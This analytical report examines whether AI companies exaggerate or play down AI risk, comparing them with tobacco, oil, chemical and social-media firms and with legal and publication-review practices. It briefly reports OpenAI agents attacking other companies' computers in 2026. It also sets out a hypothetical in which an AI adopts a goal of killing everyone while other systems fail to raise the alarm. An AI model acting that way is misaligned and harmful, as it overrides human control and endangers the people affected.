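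The dispute is sharpest over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies urged the US government not to restrict them. Anthropic didn't sign, although Amodei said he had "never advocated" a ban, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic's absence fits the capture theory, but Google and OpenAI signed even though they also sell closed models and would have gained from restrictions.

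Anthropic's treatment of its customers gives the critics better evidence. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it limited how developers could use the model to build competing language models, citing safety. At first it secretly weakened the model's answers to people it detected doing such research. After complaints, it agreed to tell these users but kept the limits. A sincere fear of AI speeding up its own development could explain the limits, but it explains the secrecy much less well.

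The accusers have interests too. Sacks is a venture capitalist. When LeCun first made the charge, he worked for Meta, which relied on open models (The Decoder, *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*). He has since started a company and an open-model project. He mentioned both in a 2026 speech at the United Nations, where he called the dangers "very widely overstated" (transcript in Belshaw (2026), *On the importance of Open Source AI*). Anthropic's defenders also have interests. Reid Hoffman, whose firm has invested in Anthropic, called it "one of the good guys" (Fortune, 2025).

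### Attention drawn away from present harms

O'Sullivan mainly complains that talk of extinction makes other harms look trivial. He describes Amazon warehouse workers whose handheld devices set their routes, monitor their bathroom breaks and fire those who fall behind. He also describes poorly paid workers, many in the Global South, who view images of abuse and violence all day to train content filters. Governments could help these people now, but he thinks they are focusing on hypothetical future systems. His example is President Biden's executive order on AI, which mentioned labour and discrimination but placed its strongest obligations on developers of the largest models.

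Ng makes almost the same complaint from the other side of the debate over regulation. He told the Senate that worries about catastrophe could distract Congress from AI products that are risky today. Neither shows that politicians would have done more about warehouses or medical software if nobody had mentioned extinction. Experiments have since tested whether talk of catastrophe makes the public care less about present harms.

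The critics also disagree about what the companies want. Ng and Sacks say companies spread fear to get heavy regulation, while O'Sullivan says the resulting story supports "minimal regulation". If both outcomes count as evidence of exaggeration, the theory is as hard to test as Baum's theory of corporate doubt. Bristow and colleagues report a more precise version, in which companies ask for rules on extremely powerful future systems to appear responsible while avoiding rules on the "lesser" technologies they already sell. An investigator could check this by comparing the bills a company supports with those it opposes.

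### Executives who say the opposite

Most leaders of the largest technology companies have dismissed the danger of extinction, which they would be less likely to do if talking about it were so profitable. In 2016 Zuckerberg said that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea "overhyped" in 2018, and in 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told WIRED he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. Cade Metz reports in his book *Genius Makers* that in 2014 Zuckerberg tried to get Elon Musk to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg apparently worried that lawmakers would come to see companies like Facebook as dangerous.

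This is strong evidence against an industry-wide plan to exaggerate, but weaker evidence about any one company. Meta gave models away and Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone, so rules limiting who may build AI could hurt both. A young company that needs billions of dollars for an unproven product also has more to gain from grand claims than Amazon does.

Altman's statements about AI risk have several possible explanations. In 2015, before he cofounded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2023 he, Hassabis and Amodei signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*. Later that year he said he didn't think everyone was going to go extinct. By November 2026 he was calling for limits on superintelligence.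 He may have changed his mind as the evidence changed, or adjusted his message to suit OpenAI's needs.

When Altman addressed Congress in 2023, he didn't mention the threat of extinction he had described in 2015, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. They write in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that he instead listed privacy, children's safety, disinformation and several other concerns. If Altman had been trying to frighten lawmakers into protecting his company, he would have had good reason to bring up extinction.

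### Fears older than the companies

The fear of superintelligence predates the companies. O'Sullivan himself traces it to remarks about runaway technological progress by the mathematician John von Neumann, which a colleague recalled in 1958, and to Irving John Good, who developed the idea in the 1960s. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought it to a wide audience in 2014. Yudkowsky and Soares say they told Altman and Musk that founding OpenAI seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger.

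This history shows that people outside AI companies can hold these fears. They may still have other incentives. Ng told the Senate that nonprofits raise money to fight "phantoms they conjured". The age of an idea also doesn't explain why a company repeats it. O'Sullivan credits the early theorists with clarifying some real questions about control, but complains that politicians and companies distort their ideas.

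Yudkowsky and Soares think the argument about executives' motives misses the point, because whether a company profits from a warning doesn't affect how a very intelligent machine would behave. Ng largely agrees with setting motives aside. He writes that they are hard to guess, so he prefers to argue about policies on their merits.

He also gave the Senate an argument from probability, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives. He estimated a less than 0.1 percent chance that, in the next century, a leading AI system would adopt a goal that involves wiping out humanity. He gave a 1 percent chance that other leading systems would fail to raise the alarm or stop it, and a 1 percent chance that it would gain the means to kill everyone. Multiplied together, these give a chance of less than one in ten million.

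Ng called the calculation hypothetical and his assumptions debatable. The result depends heavily on how the steps are related. If leading systems share similar training, a fault in one could appear in the others. A system able to evade detection might also be good at gaining power. Raising the last two figures to 20 and 10 percent makes the result one in 50,000. Ng supported his first figure by saying that advanced systems already know people want them to obey the law and avoid harm. OpenAI agents' attacks on other companies' computers in 2026 suggest that this knowledge isn't enough, though the attacks fell far short of trying to kill anyone.

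### The slowdown calls of 2026

Statements and actions by OpenAI and Anthropic in June 2026 can support either side of this debate. On June 2, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reported early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Two days later, Anthropic warned that the same process could increase the risk of people losing control. Stan reported that within about two weeks, both companies had released their most powerful models yet, offered developers free tools and filed to sell shares. Nolan's *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (2026) put Anthropic's value at almost $1 trillion.

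Anthropic's warning about AI could also serve as advertising. In *When AI builds itself*, the company disclosed that its Claude models had written more than 80 percent of the code it added in May. In a standard test of making a small AI training program run faster, its best model's average speedup had risen from about 3 times to about 52 times in a year. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times. These figures support a fear of AI that builds its own successors, but they would also appeal to investors.

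The company included several caveats that a pure advertisement would probably leave out. Its engineers were each merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but it said this figure was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. It also said that a striking result by AI agents in safety research hadn't transferred cleanly to full-scale models. Lawyers preparing a share sale might insist on the same caveats, so their presence doesn't show whether the warning was sincere.

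Anthropic made the modest argument that people would benefit from having a way to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, in a passage quoted by Scientific American. EM360Tech explained that Anthropic wanted several companies to slow down together and did not propose to stop alone. A company might well make this offer sincerely, because by stopping alone it could lose its lead without making the world much safer, but it could also make the offer insincerely if it expected its rivals to refuse. The company in front might benefit even if everyone accepted, since an equal slowdown would preserve its lead.

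Fortune (2026) reported that in July, researchers at the leading companies also asked governments to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This suggests that the concern extends beyond executives and publicists, although many researchers have a financial stake in their employers. Amodei renewed his call for a slower pace in September and November. In a statement written after its June proposal, OpenAI said that it should put safety requirements ahead of faster progress if it couldn't have both, and it asked Congress for mandatory national rules.

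Warning of danger can also backfire. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing unspecified national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Anthropic responded by disabling Fable for everyone. Nobody has shown that its warnings caused the order, but government restrictions are a foreseeable result when a company keeps describing its products as dangerous.

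### When an act is evidence of belief

A company could have called for a slowdown whether or not it was sincere, so its actions may reveal more about what it believes. A costly signal is an act that someone would lose by taking if they didn't mean it, which makes it better evidence of belief than words.

Suppose two companies say their next model is dangerous. The sincere one privately thinks there is a 2 percent chance of an accident that would cost it $20 billion, while the insincere one puts the chance at 0.1 percent. Delaying the model for extra safety work would cost either company $300 million and halve the chance of an accident. The sincere company expects the delay to save it $200 million, for a net cost of $100 million. The insincere company expects to save only $10 million, for a net cost of $290 million.

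Now suppose the delay also improves the company's reputation. If that improvement is worth $150 million, only the sincere company will delay, so a delay is evidence of sincerity. If it is worth $500 million because the company is about to sell shares, both companies will delay. The cost of Anthropic's training delay in November, or of OpenAI's two-week pause of some training after the Hugging Face attack, therefore doesn't by itself prove that the company was sincere. An observer also needs to estimate what each company gained.

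### How a company could do both

A company could exaggerate one danger and play down another. It can warn that AI may someday escape human control without saying how likely any particular release is to cause harm, and nobody can easily sue over such a general warning. But if it admits that a chatbot it sells today has encouraged users to hurt themselves, it could face lawsuits at once. It therefore has reason to talk more freely about distant or industry-wide dangers than about those of its own product.

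Some present dangers can also help companies advertise their models. A model that finds thousands of software vulnerabilities could help a criminal break into a bank, but it could also help the bank repair its systems. A chatbot that harms distressed users has no such appeal. If companies both exaggerate and play down danger, they would probably be most open about dangers that demonstrate ability and most guarded about those that look like defects.

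If a company means what it says, its private documents, investor filings and lobbying should broadly match its public warnings, and it should make some sacrifices even when they bring little publicity. The other accounts predict different patterns.

| Evidence | The company plays danger down | The company exaggerates danger | The company does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private documents | Staff rate the danger higher than public statements do | Staff rate it lower, or discuss warnings as marketing | Staff worry more about current products, and less about distant dangers, than the company does in public |
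| Investor filings | Admit dangers that executives dismiss elsewhere | Give catastrophe less weight than executives' speeches do | Describe industry-wide dangers at length and known product faults vaguely |
| Lobbying | Opposes most binding safety rules | Supports rules that burden rivals more than itself | Supports rules for future systems and opposes liability for current products |
| Costly acts | Avoids visible precautions, but may quietly protect itself | Takes precautions mainly when publicity repays the cost | Delays future models but keeps faulty, profitable products on sale |

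## What documents from tobacco, oil, chemical and social media companies show

Baum's comparison between AI and tobacco relies on archives of internal company documents, which researchers have checked against the companies' public statements. The largest archives come from tobacco, oil and chemical companies, and a smaller, more recent one comes from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

### Tobacco

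Two surgeons linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and an article in a leading medical journal confirmed the link in 1950. In 1954 the heads of the biggest US tobacco companies responded by founding the Tobacco Industry Research Committee with John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill convinced them that funding science was better than shunning it, because they could use research to create doubt.

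The companies said publicly that the committee would pay for independent research into whether smoking caused lung cancer. Internal documents from one of them, Brown & Williamson, show that the companies wanted to persuade people that the danger was unproven, as Bero reports in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*. In 1978 Brown & Williamson's general counsel, Ernest Pepples, told its chairman that the committee, by then renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, had begun as "a public relations effort". He added that the council's research also helped the industry find scientists who would testify for it. Lawyers had made many of the council's funding decisions since 1966.

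Although Pepples was writing 24 years after the committee's founding, his memo is unusually good evidence because he was a senior executive explaining to his chairman what the research was for. A worried scientist's memo shows only that somebody in a company knew of a danger.

The companies later used similar methods against evidence that secondhand smoke is harmful. In 1981 Takeshi Hirayama published an influential study linking passive smoking to lung cancer. Tobacco companies paid for a Japanese study to support their argument that Hirayama had misclassified some of his subjects. A law firm managed the project and an industry scientist supervised it. The published paper acknowledged funding from tobacco companies but named only a consultant as its author. E. Yano, one of the original Japanese investigators, had kept the data and later showed that including what the consultant left out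 changed the conclusion.

A 1998 study by Bero and Deborah Barnes compared the conclusions of 106 review articles on passive smoking with their authors' ties to the tobacco industry. Authors with ties concluded that passive smoking was harmless in 29 of 31 reviews (94 percent), compared with 10 of 75 (13 percent) for authors without ties. After accounting for quality, peer review, subject and year, Barnes and Bero found that industry ties were the only factor that predicted a review's conclusion. Bero describes the difference as about 90 times, which is a ratio of odds. Authors with ties were about seven times as likely to call passive smoking harmless.

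Readers therefore couldn't have identified the industry's reviews by checking how careful the work was. The study doesn't show that money changed anyone's mind, because the companies may have hired scientists who already agreed with them. Some of the industry's criticisms were also valid, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) revised its 1992 assessment of passive smoking in response. Bero thinks the revisions improved the assessment, although the volume of comments probably delayed its release.

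*Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document, prepared for a large British tobacco company, which shows that the tobacco industry also knew its voluntary limits on marketing were ineffective. The companies promoted these limits to head off binding rules and gain credibility with governments. The AI firms that joined the White House accord in September 2026 may well intend to keep it, but their internal planning documents would be much better evidence of their intentions than the accord.

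### Oil

The most systematic comparison of private and public statements is *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017). It covers 187 documents on climate change from Exxon, Mobil and ExxonMobil, the company they formed by merging in 1999. These include 36 "advertorials", advertisements written like opinion articles, which the companies had placed in The New York Times. Supran and Oreskes recorded whether each document's writers accepted or doubted that global warming was real and caused by people. One researcher coded all 187. To check the method, both independently coded a random sample of 36 documents, and they agreed on the overall position 89 percent of the time.

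| Type of document | Number | Number with a position on human-caused warming | Share of those accepting it | Share of all documents doubting that warming can be limited at an acceptable cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 80% | 9% |
| Peer-reviewed publications | 72 | 47 | 83% | 3% |
| Other publications, such as speeches and pamphlets | 47 | 35 | 66% | 19% |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 12% | 64% |

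Of the 26 advertorials with a position, 81 percent expressed doubt about human-caused warming.

The 80 percent figure for internal documents depends on Supran and Oreskes's choice not to count doubts that were reasonable when written. They excused doubt that the world was warming if the document dated from 1990 or earlier, and doubt that people were the cause if it dated from 1995 or earlier. Those were the years in which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, first reached each conclusion. Nearly all the internal documents date from before 1990. If all doubts count, 17 percent of the internal documents that take a position simply accept human-caused warming, 61 percent mix acceptance with doubt, and 22 percent express only doubt.

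Exxon's private view in the early 1980s was more uncertain than the headline figure suggests. In a 1982 briefing, its staff wrote that there was no clear evidence yet that the earth was warming. They also estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would raise the average temperature by 1.3 to 3.1°C. Most of the advertorials repeated only the doubts, and they ran after the science had become firmer. The companies' own scientists published papers accepting human-caused warming in the same years, so a change of mind can't explain the difference between the briefing and the advertorials.

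Much of this was selective omission. Twenty-four of the documents, seven of them internal, discussed the possibility that limits on emissions would leave some fossil fuels unusable, but no advertorial mentioned it. Some advertorials went further. One in 2000 used a graph of past sea temperatures in the Sargasso Sea to cast doubt on human-caused warming. Lloyd Keigwin, the scientist who produced the data, called this "very misleading", because one part of the Atlantic can't represent the whole planet.

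ExxonMobil objected that the study conflated Exxon and Mobil. The objection was reasonable because most of the internal documents came from Exxon, while the advertorials from before the merger were Mobil's, and what Exxon knew privately doesn't show that Mobil was lying. *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (Supran and Oreskes, 2020) responds by citing a 1983 Mobil report in which staff described possible warming of 3 to 6°F, rising seas and the risk that governments would restrict fossil fuels. In 1995, Mobil also helped write an industry primer that rejected the arguments of climate contrarians. Two years later, Mobil told readers of The New York Times that nobody yet knew "what role man-made greenhouse gases might play in warming the planet".

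The company also complained that the study had missed many advertorials. Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Addendum to 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, widened the search to 1,448 advertisements. In this larger set, 72 percent of the advertisements from 1989 to 2004 expressed doubt, down from 81 percent in the original study. Across all the years they searched, the share was 51 percent. The lower figures did not change the conclusion for 1989 to 2004, the period that matters most.

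Both sides of this dispute have an interest in its outcome. ExxonMobil paid for an outside review that criticised the study. The Rockefeller Family Fund helped pay for the study, and both its authors have since given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies. But the documents are public, so anyone who doubts the coding can repeat it.

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) then tested the accuracy of Exxon's private forecasts. It compared 16 temperature projections, from seven internal memos and five scientific papers dated 1977 to 2003, with observed temperatures up to 2019. Exxon's scientists had produced 12 of the projections, usually with academic colleagues, and had taken the other four from outside research. On average, the projections showed warming of 0.20°C per decade, about the same as independent models of the time.

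Between 63 and 83 percent of the projections matched the warming that followed, depending on how the researchers counted. They also gave each projection a skill score, which is how much smaller its typical error was, in percent, than that of a forecast of no temperature change. If a projection was typically wrong by 0.2°C and the no-change forecast by 0.8°C, the projection would score 75 percent. Exxon's own models averaged 72 percent. The predictions NASA scientist James Hansen gave Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 percent.

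In 2000 ExxonMobil's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists didn't understand the climate well enough to make "reasonable predictions". His statement was misleading because the company's own scientists had been making such predictions for over two decades and had considered them worth reporting to management and publishing. Those scientists couldn't have known in 1982 how accurate their predictions would turn out to be, and Raymond shouldn't be judged with hindsight either.

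### Chemicals

PFAS are a large family of chemicals that companies have used since the 1940s in products such as non-stick pans and stain-resistant fabrics. They break down extremely slowly and build up in people's bodies. In *The Devil they Knew* (2023), Gaber, Bero and Woodruff studied 39 documents from 1961 to 2006 concerning DuPont and 3M, the two largest PFAS makers. They looked for six methods that other industries had used to influence science, and compared what the companies knew with published research.

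In 1970 a DuPont employee noted that the company's laboratory had found C8, a chemical used to make Teflon, to be "highly toxic when inhaled". In 1979 the laboratory reported that two dogs had died after swallowing a single dose of a closely related compound. DuPont didn't publish these findings, and Gaber and colleagues conclude that it also didn't report them to the EPA, although the law required it to. An executive wrote a request on one 1994 memo for it to be destroyed.

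How long the companies knew before everyone else depends on what counts as public knowledge. An independent panel did not establish that C8 harmed people until 2011, some 40 years after the DuPont note. But outside researchers were publishing evidence of liver damage in animals during the 1980s, and 3M's medical director reported in 1980 that the chemicals were accumulating in workers' blood. Gaber and colleagues also give a more cautious estimate of the gap, at least 21 years.

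DuPont's handling of its workers' liver tests shows how a company can avoid learning something unwelcome. In 1978 its doctor found raised liver enzymes, a possible sign of liver damage, at nearly four times the rate in employees who worked near Teflon as in employees elsewhere. DuPont had two laboratories check the samples. Their results followed the same pattern, but the laboratories defined "normal" differently, and DuPont chose the more permissive definition. It then reported internally that there was "no conclusive evidence" of a problem caused by the work. Because DuPont used this reassuring conclusion inside the company too, an investigator would have needed the laboratory results to find the problem, since its internal reports would have matched its public statements.

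DuPont's handling of the chemical C8 was closer to deliberate concealment. Around 1980 the company asked about the pregnancies of exposed workers and found that two of eight babies had been born with defects of the eyes or face. It moved women away from the chemical and presented this as a precaution. In 1981 it prepared an answer for employees that said, "We know of no evidence of birth defects caused by C-8 at DuPont." Two cases can't prove a cause, so the company could defend the sentence as literally true. The answer also promised further investigation because of results from 3M, but workers who read it wouldn't have learned about the two babies.

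Gaber and colleagues conclude that the PFAS makers relied more on silence than on spreading doubt. The companies may have done so partly because few outsiders were studying these chemicals. A search for published research on their toxicity found only 66 papers from before 1980. Exxon couldn't have kept global warming quiet in the same way, because university and government scientists were publishing the same findings.

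DuPont's silence also cost it little for a long time. The company eventually paid $16.45 million, then a record, to settle the EPA's case over its failure to report what it knew. It was earning $1 billion a year from C8, so the settlement equaled about six days of that revenue. Later injury claims came to $670.7 million, but by then decades had passed.

### Social media

Meta's documents reached the public much sooner. In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal published internal research that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied before leaving the company. Researchers had written on a 2019 slide about Instagram, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." In March 2021 Zuckerberg had told Congress that research showed social apps could benefit mental health.

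Both statements could be true. Meta replied that the figure referred to girls who already had concerns about their bodies, and that on 11 of the 12 problems its researchers asked about, girls who struggled with the problem said more often that Instagram helped than hurt. The surveys also measured what teenagers believed about Instagram's effect on them, which may differ from its actual effect. Still, Meta had the unfavourable result for well over a year without publishing it, and it became public through a whistleblower.

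In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams ruled that Meta could not withhold some communications between its lawyers and researchers from the District of Columbia, which was suing the company over harm to young users. Such communications are normally privileged, meaning that a company can keep them secret. Williams applied the crime-fraud exception, which ends the privilege when a client uses legal advice to further a crime or fraud. Her reason was that the lawyers had advised researchers to block or remove findings that might increase Meta's liability. Meta said that the discussions were routine and that nobody had deleted any research. The ruling did not decide whether Meta had deceived the public.

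### How the documents came out, and which ones did not

These comparisons are possible only when private documents become public, which has usually taken decades. Whistleblowers began circulating tobacco papers in the mid-1990s, and a legal settlement with 46 states released millions more in 1998, 44 years after the companies founded their research committee. The lawyer Robert Bilott obtained the PFAS documents through litigation against DuPont that began in 1998. Documents can also become public without a lawsuit. Journalists uncovered Exxon's papers in 2015, 38 years after the earliest was written, and ExxonMobil then published some of them to argue that critics had quoted it selectively.

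Even a large archive can't show how common deception is, because researchers mostly study companies that somebody has already accused. Suppose 100 companies discover that a product is dangerous and 20 of them hide it. Lawsuits then open the files of 10 companies that hid the danger and 4 that didn't. Concealment appears in 71 percent of those 14 archives, although the true rate is 20 percent. Researchers therefore can't use four notorious industries to establish how likely an AI company is to mislead people.

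The documents within an archive may be unrepresentative too. Bilott gathered the 39 PFAS documents to win lawsuits against the manufacturers, so he had little reason to look for memos that made the manufacturers look careful. Companies can also make their archives look reassuring by not creating damaging documents in the first place. In 1986 a Brown & Williamson lawyer advised that the company's parent should "cease producing information" abroad that might help people suing it.

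### How well the comparison fits AI

The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI have warned publicly that AI might kill everyone, while tobacco companies gave no comparable warning about cigarettes. This is the most obvious weakness in the comparison, but it matters less than it seems to, because ExxonMobil also told the truth in public, mostly in technical papers that few people read. Half of its peer-reviewed papers had 21 citations or fewer, while its advertorials appeared in a newspaper with millions of readers. An honest technical report from an AI company therefore doesn't show that the company is equally honest with customers or legislators. Researchers would also have to compare the company's private and public statements separately for each danger, since it may be franker about some than others.

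Much of the danger from AI lies in the future, as it did for global warming in 1982. Exxon's scientists did not expect anyone to detect human-caused warming until about 2000. The important difference is that they largely agreed with everyone else who had studied the question. Their estimate of 1.3 to 3.1°C of warming overlapped with the 1.5 to 4.5°C given by leading research institutions. There is no such agreement about losing control of AI, as the gulf between Hinton's and Ng's estimates of the risk of catastrophe suggests.

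This disagreement would make it very hard to repeat the ExxonMobil study on an AI company. Supran and Oreskes could separate reasonable from unreasonable doubt because the IPCC had reached its conclusions in known years. Nobody can name a year when doubt about loss of control became unreasonable, and many informed people still consider it reasonable. A researcher could still check whether an executive gives a higher estimate of the risk in private than in public, because that doesn't require knowing the correct estimate.

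The older cases fit present harms much better. A company that runs a chatbot can count how often distressed users talk to it about suicide and check what it tells them, just as Meta could survey teenagers and DuPont could test its workers' blood. Outsiders have no equivalent records, so the company could say nothing. The same is true of tests on models that a company hasn't released. But most of the arguments about whether superintelligent AI could be controlled are already public, so a company that wanted to reassure people would have to dispute them openly, as the oil companies did.

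AI also changes too quickly for the usual methods of disclosure. Lawsuits exposed DuPont about 30 years after its 1970 note, but they still helped people because the chemicals remained in their water and blood. AI companies replace their models within months, and Amodei's forecast of a swarm taking over the internet covers only the next six to twelve months. Haugen's disclosures came about two years after Meta's researchers made their slide. That was faster than in the tobacco or oil cases, but it would be too late to affect the release of an AI model.

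## How legal and communications departments shape what is said

Lawyers were involved in most of the older cases, from choosing tobacco research to advising staff not to create records. AI companies' lawyers and communications staff can review research before publication, write exit contracts, tell an employee to delete a post, and demand documents from critics. All of these practices have legitimate uses, and lawyers may advise silence even at a company that has nothing to hide.

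### Why an honest company's lawyer may advise silence

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand the other's relevant documents, even very private ones, through a process called discovery. MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025) reports that a judge made OpenAI hand over records of its board's brief dismissal of Altman because they were relevant to a suit by Elon Musk. In March 2026, another judge ordered the company to produce Greg Brockman's journal for plaintiffs in a separate case, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a site that follows AI litigation.

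A written warning is risky in discovery because it can prove that a company knew about a danger. Suppose an engineer notices that a chatbot sometimes encourages distressed users to hurt themselves. If she writes a memo, the company fixes the fault in four months, after seven people have been injured. If she says nothing, the fault lasts a year and 20 people are injured. Every victim sues and wins $2 million. If there is a memo, each victim also has a 30 percent chance of being awarded $20 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the company rather than compensate the victim. The company would then pay an average of $56 million with the memo and $40 million without it, even though the memo prevented 13 injuries. The memo saves the company money only if the chance of punitive damages is below about 19 percent.

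A phone call would be cheaper than either. The company would pay only $14 million if the engineer warned her manager aloud, the company fixed the fault just as quickly, and nobody could later prove the call took place. A lawyer could recommend this in good faith, since users would be no worse off. But staff forget conversations and change jobs, so a company that avoids writing things down may lose track of its faults.

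The law also gives companies some reasons to keep records. A court can find a company negligent for missing a fault it should have found, and a memo followed by a prompt repair can show that the company took care. Plaintiffs can question an engineer under oath about what she told her manager, whether or not she wrote it down.

In-house ethics teams are unpopular because they leave a company with more evidence against it than it would have without them. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* explains that their job includes spelling out risks that could cause legal trouble if they came up in discovery.

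### Teaching staff what not to write

Meta claimed attorney-client privilege for its lawyers' advice to researchers. That privilege covers only confidential messages that seek or give legal advice. Without it, clients might be afraid to ask lawyers about their own mistakes. Privilege protects the message but not the facts in it, so an engineer who told a lawyer about a fault would still have to testify about the fault. Copying a lawyer on an ordinary business email does not make the email privileged.

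The U.S. Department of Justice (2022) alleged in a court filing that Google had spent almost a decade training employees to use attorney-client privilege to hide ordinary business messages. The training, called "Communicate with Care", taught them to add a lawyer, a privilege label and a generic request for advice to sensitive emails. The copied lawyers often did not reply. Judge Amit Mehta, who was hearing the government's search antitrust case against Google, called the practice "eyebrow raising" but probably not punishable, according to ABA Journal's *Google's 'privileged' email labeling, said to prevent lawsuit disclosure, was 'eyebrow raising'*.

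Mehta's August 2024 ruling confirmed much of the government's account. ABA Journal's *Federal judge who ruled against Google is 'taken aback' by its efforts* reports that he found employees had followed the advice so diligently that Google's outside lawyers at first withheld tens of thousands of non-privileged records. Google had also deleted employees' chats after 24 hours by default since 2008, and it continued after receiving a notice to preserve evidence. It told staff to avoid terms such as "market share" and "dominance", along with metaphors about war or sport.

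Mehta concluded that Google had "trained its employees, rather effectively, not to create 'bad' evidence". He imposed no penalty because he could rule against Google without assuming that the deleted chats were damaging. But he warned that the company "may not be so lucky" next time. In a separate case about online advertising, Judge Leonie Brinkema called Google's policies on preserving evidence "absolutely inappropriate and improper", according to Legal Dive.

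These cases affect what an investigator should conclude from finding no alarming emails, although they were about competition and so don't show that Google hid anything about AI risk. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a company is hiding a danger, and only a company that is hiding one has incriminating emails. If 80 percent of such companies leave an incriminating email behind, finding none lowers the chance of concealment to 17 percent. If training reduces that 80 percent to 20, finding none lowers the chance only to 44 percent.

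### Reviewing research before publication

Most companies check their scientists' papers for trade secrets. In 2020 Google also added a review of "sensitive topics", according to Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020), which draws on internal pages, correspondence and interviews. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying subjects such as face analysis or the classification of people by race, gender or politics. The list also included self-driving vehicles, systems that recommend content, and bias in Google's own services.

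The review could change a paper's meaning. A senior manager told researchers writing a paper on recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they shouldn't hide from the real challenges. Reuters saw a draft that raised concerns about disinformation, unfair results and "political polarization". The published version instead said that the systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". The researchers also removed all references to Google's products, including YouTube.

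Researchers and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails about another paper, on AI systems that reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material. According to a person familiar with the matter, the researchers wrote in a draft that this could infringe copyright or break European privacy law, but removed the passage after the review. Google still published the main finding, including that a system had reproduced a page of a Harry Potter novel, but readers were not told that Google's own researchers thought the behavior might be illegal.

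Google declined to comment on the Reuters report. On its website, the company said its scientists had "substantial" freedom, and Jeff Dean, a senior vice president, said they had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. That number is hard to reconcile with a ban on criticism, but it doesn't show how many of the papers reviewers had softened. Margaret Mitchell, who helped lead Google's AI ethics team, said that blocking papers for reasons unrelated to their scientific quality would be "a serious problem of censorship".

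Her colleague Timnit Gebru left Google that month after a dispute over a paper arguing that language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, could disadvantage marginalized people. Gebru says Google fired her for questioning an order not to publish the paper, while Google says it accepted her resignation. Dean complained that the paper dwelt on possible harms without discussing work already under way to reduce them. This could be a fair scientific criticism, but a communications department might also want that work mentioned. Reuters couldn't establish whether the paper had gone through the sensitive topics review.

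In an April 2025 Financial Times report, seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists said the company had tightened its vetting of papers, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers needed several approvals, and some papers had to wait six months, according to Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). It is reasonable for a business to delay a paper so that rivals can't copy a new technique, but a delay is harder to justify when the paper is about a danger the public already faces.

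Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* relays the more serious claim that the company held back work that made its own models look weaker than others. The article says DeepMind also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which a company interested only in promoting itself would presumably have published. DeepMind may have worried that OpenAI would retaliate by publishing research on weaknesses in DeepMind's models. If both companies avoid exposing each other's faults, outsiders lose one of the few sources with the skill and computing power to find them.

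OpenAI has faced a similar accusation about its economic research. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* cites a December 2025 Wired report that the company had become "more guarded" about publishing unfavourable economic findings, including data on jobs that AI might replace. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI in September, wrote in a farewell message that his team was torn between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one colleague also left, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

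The head of OpenAI's economic research team reportedly answers to Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, who became known for managing political crises for President Clinton. The team had recently published a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. The finding may well be accurate, but readers can't tell whether Lehane would have let the team publish an equally careful study showing that AI was destroying jobs. Reuters compared a draft with a published paper, which is stronger evidence than a departing employee's message.

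Publishing limits can also grow without anyone trying to hide bad news. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, said when he left in 2024 that the constraints had "become too much". He said the company was so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he struggled to publish on everything he cared about. If five departments can each reject a paper and each independently approves 90 percent of them, only 59 percent will pass all five. Papers about danger will pass less often if the legal, policy and communications departments are all nervous about it.

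### Contracts that kept former employees quiet

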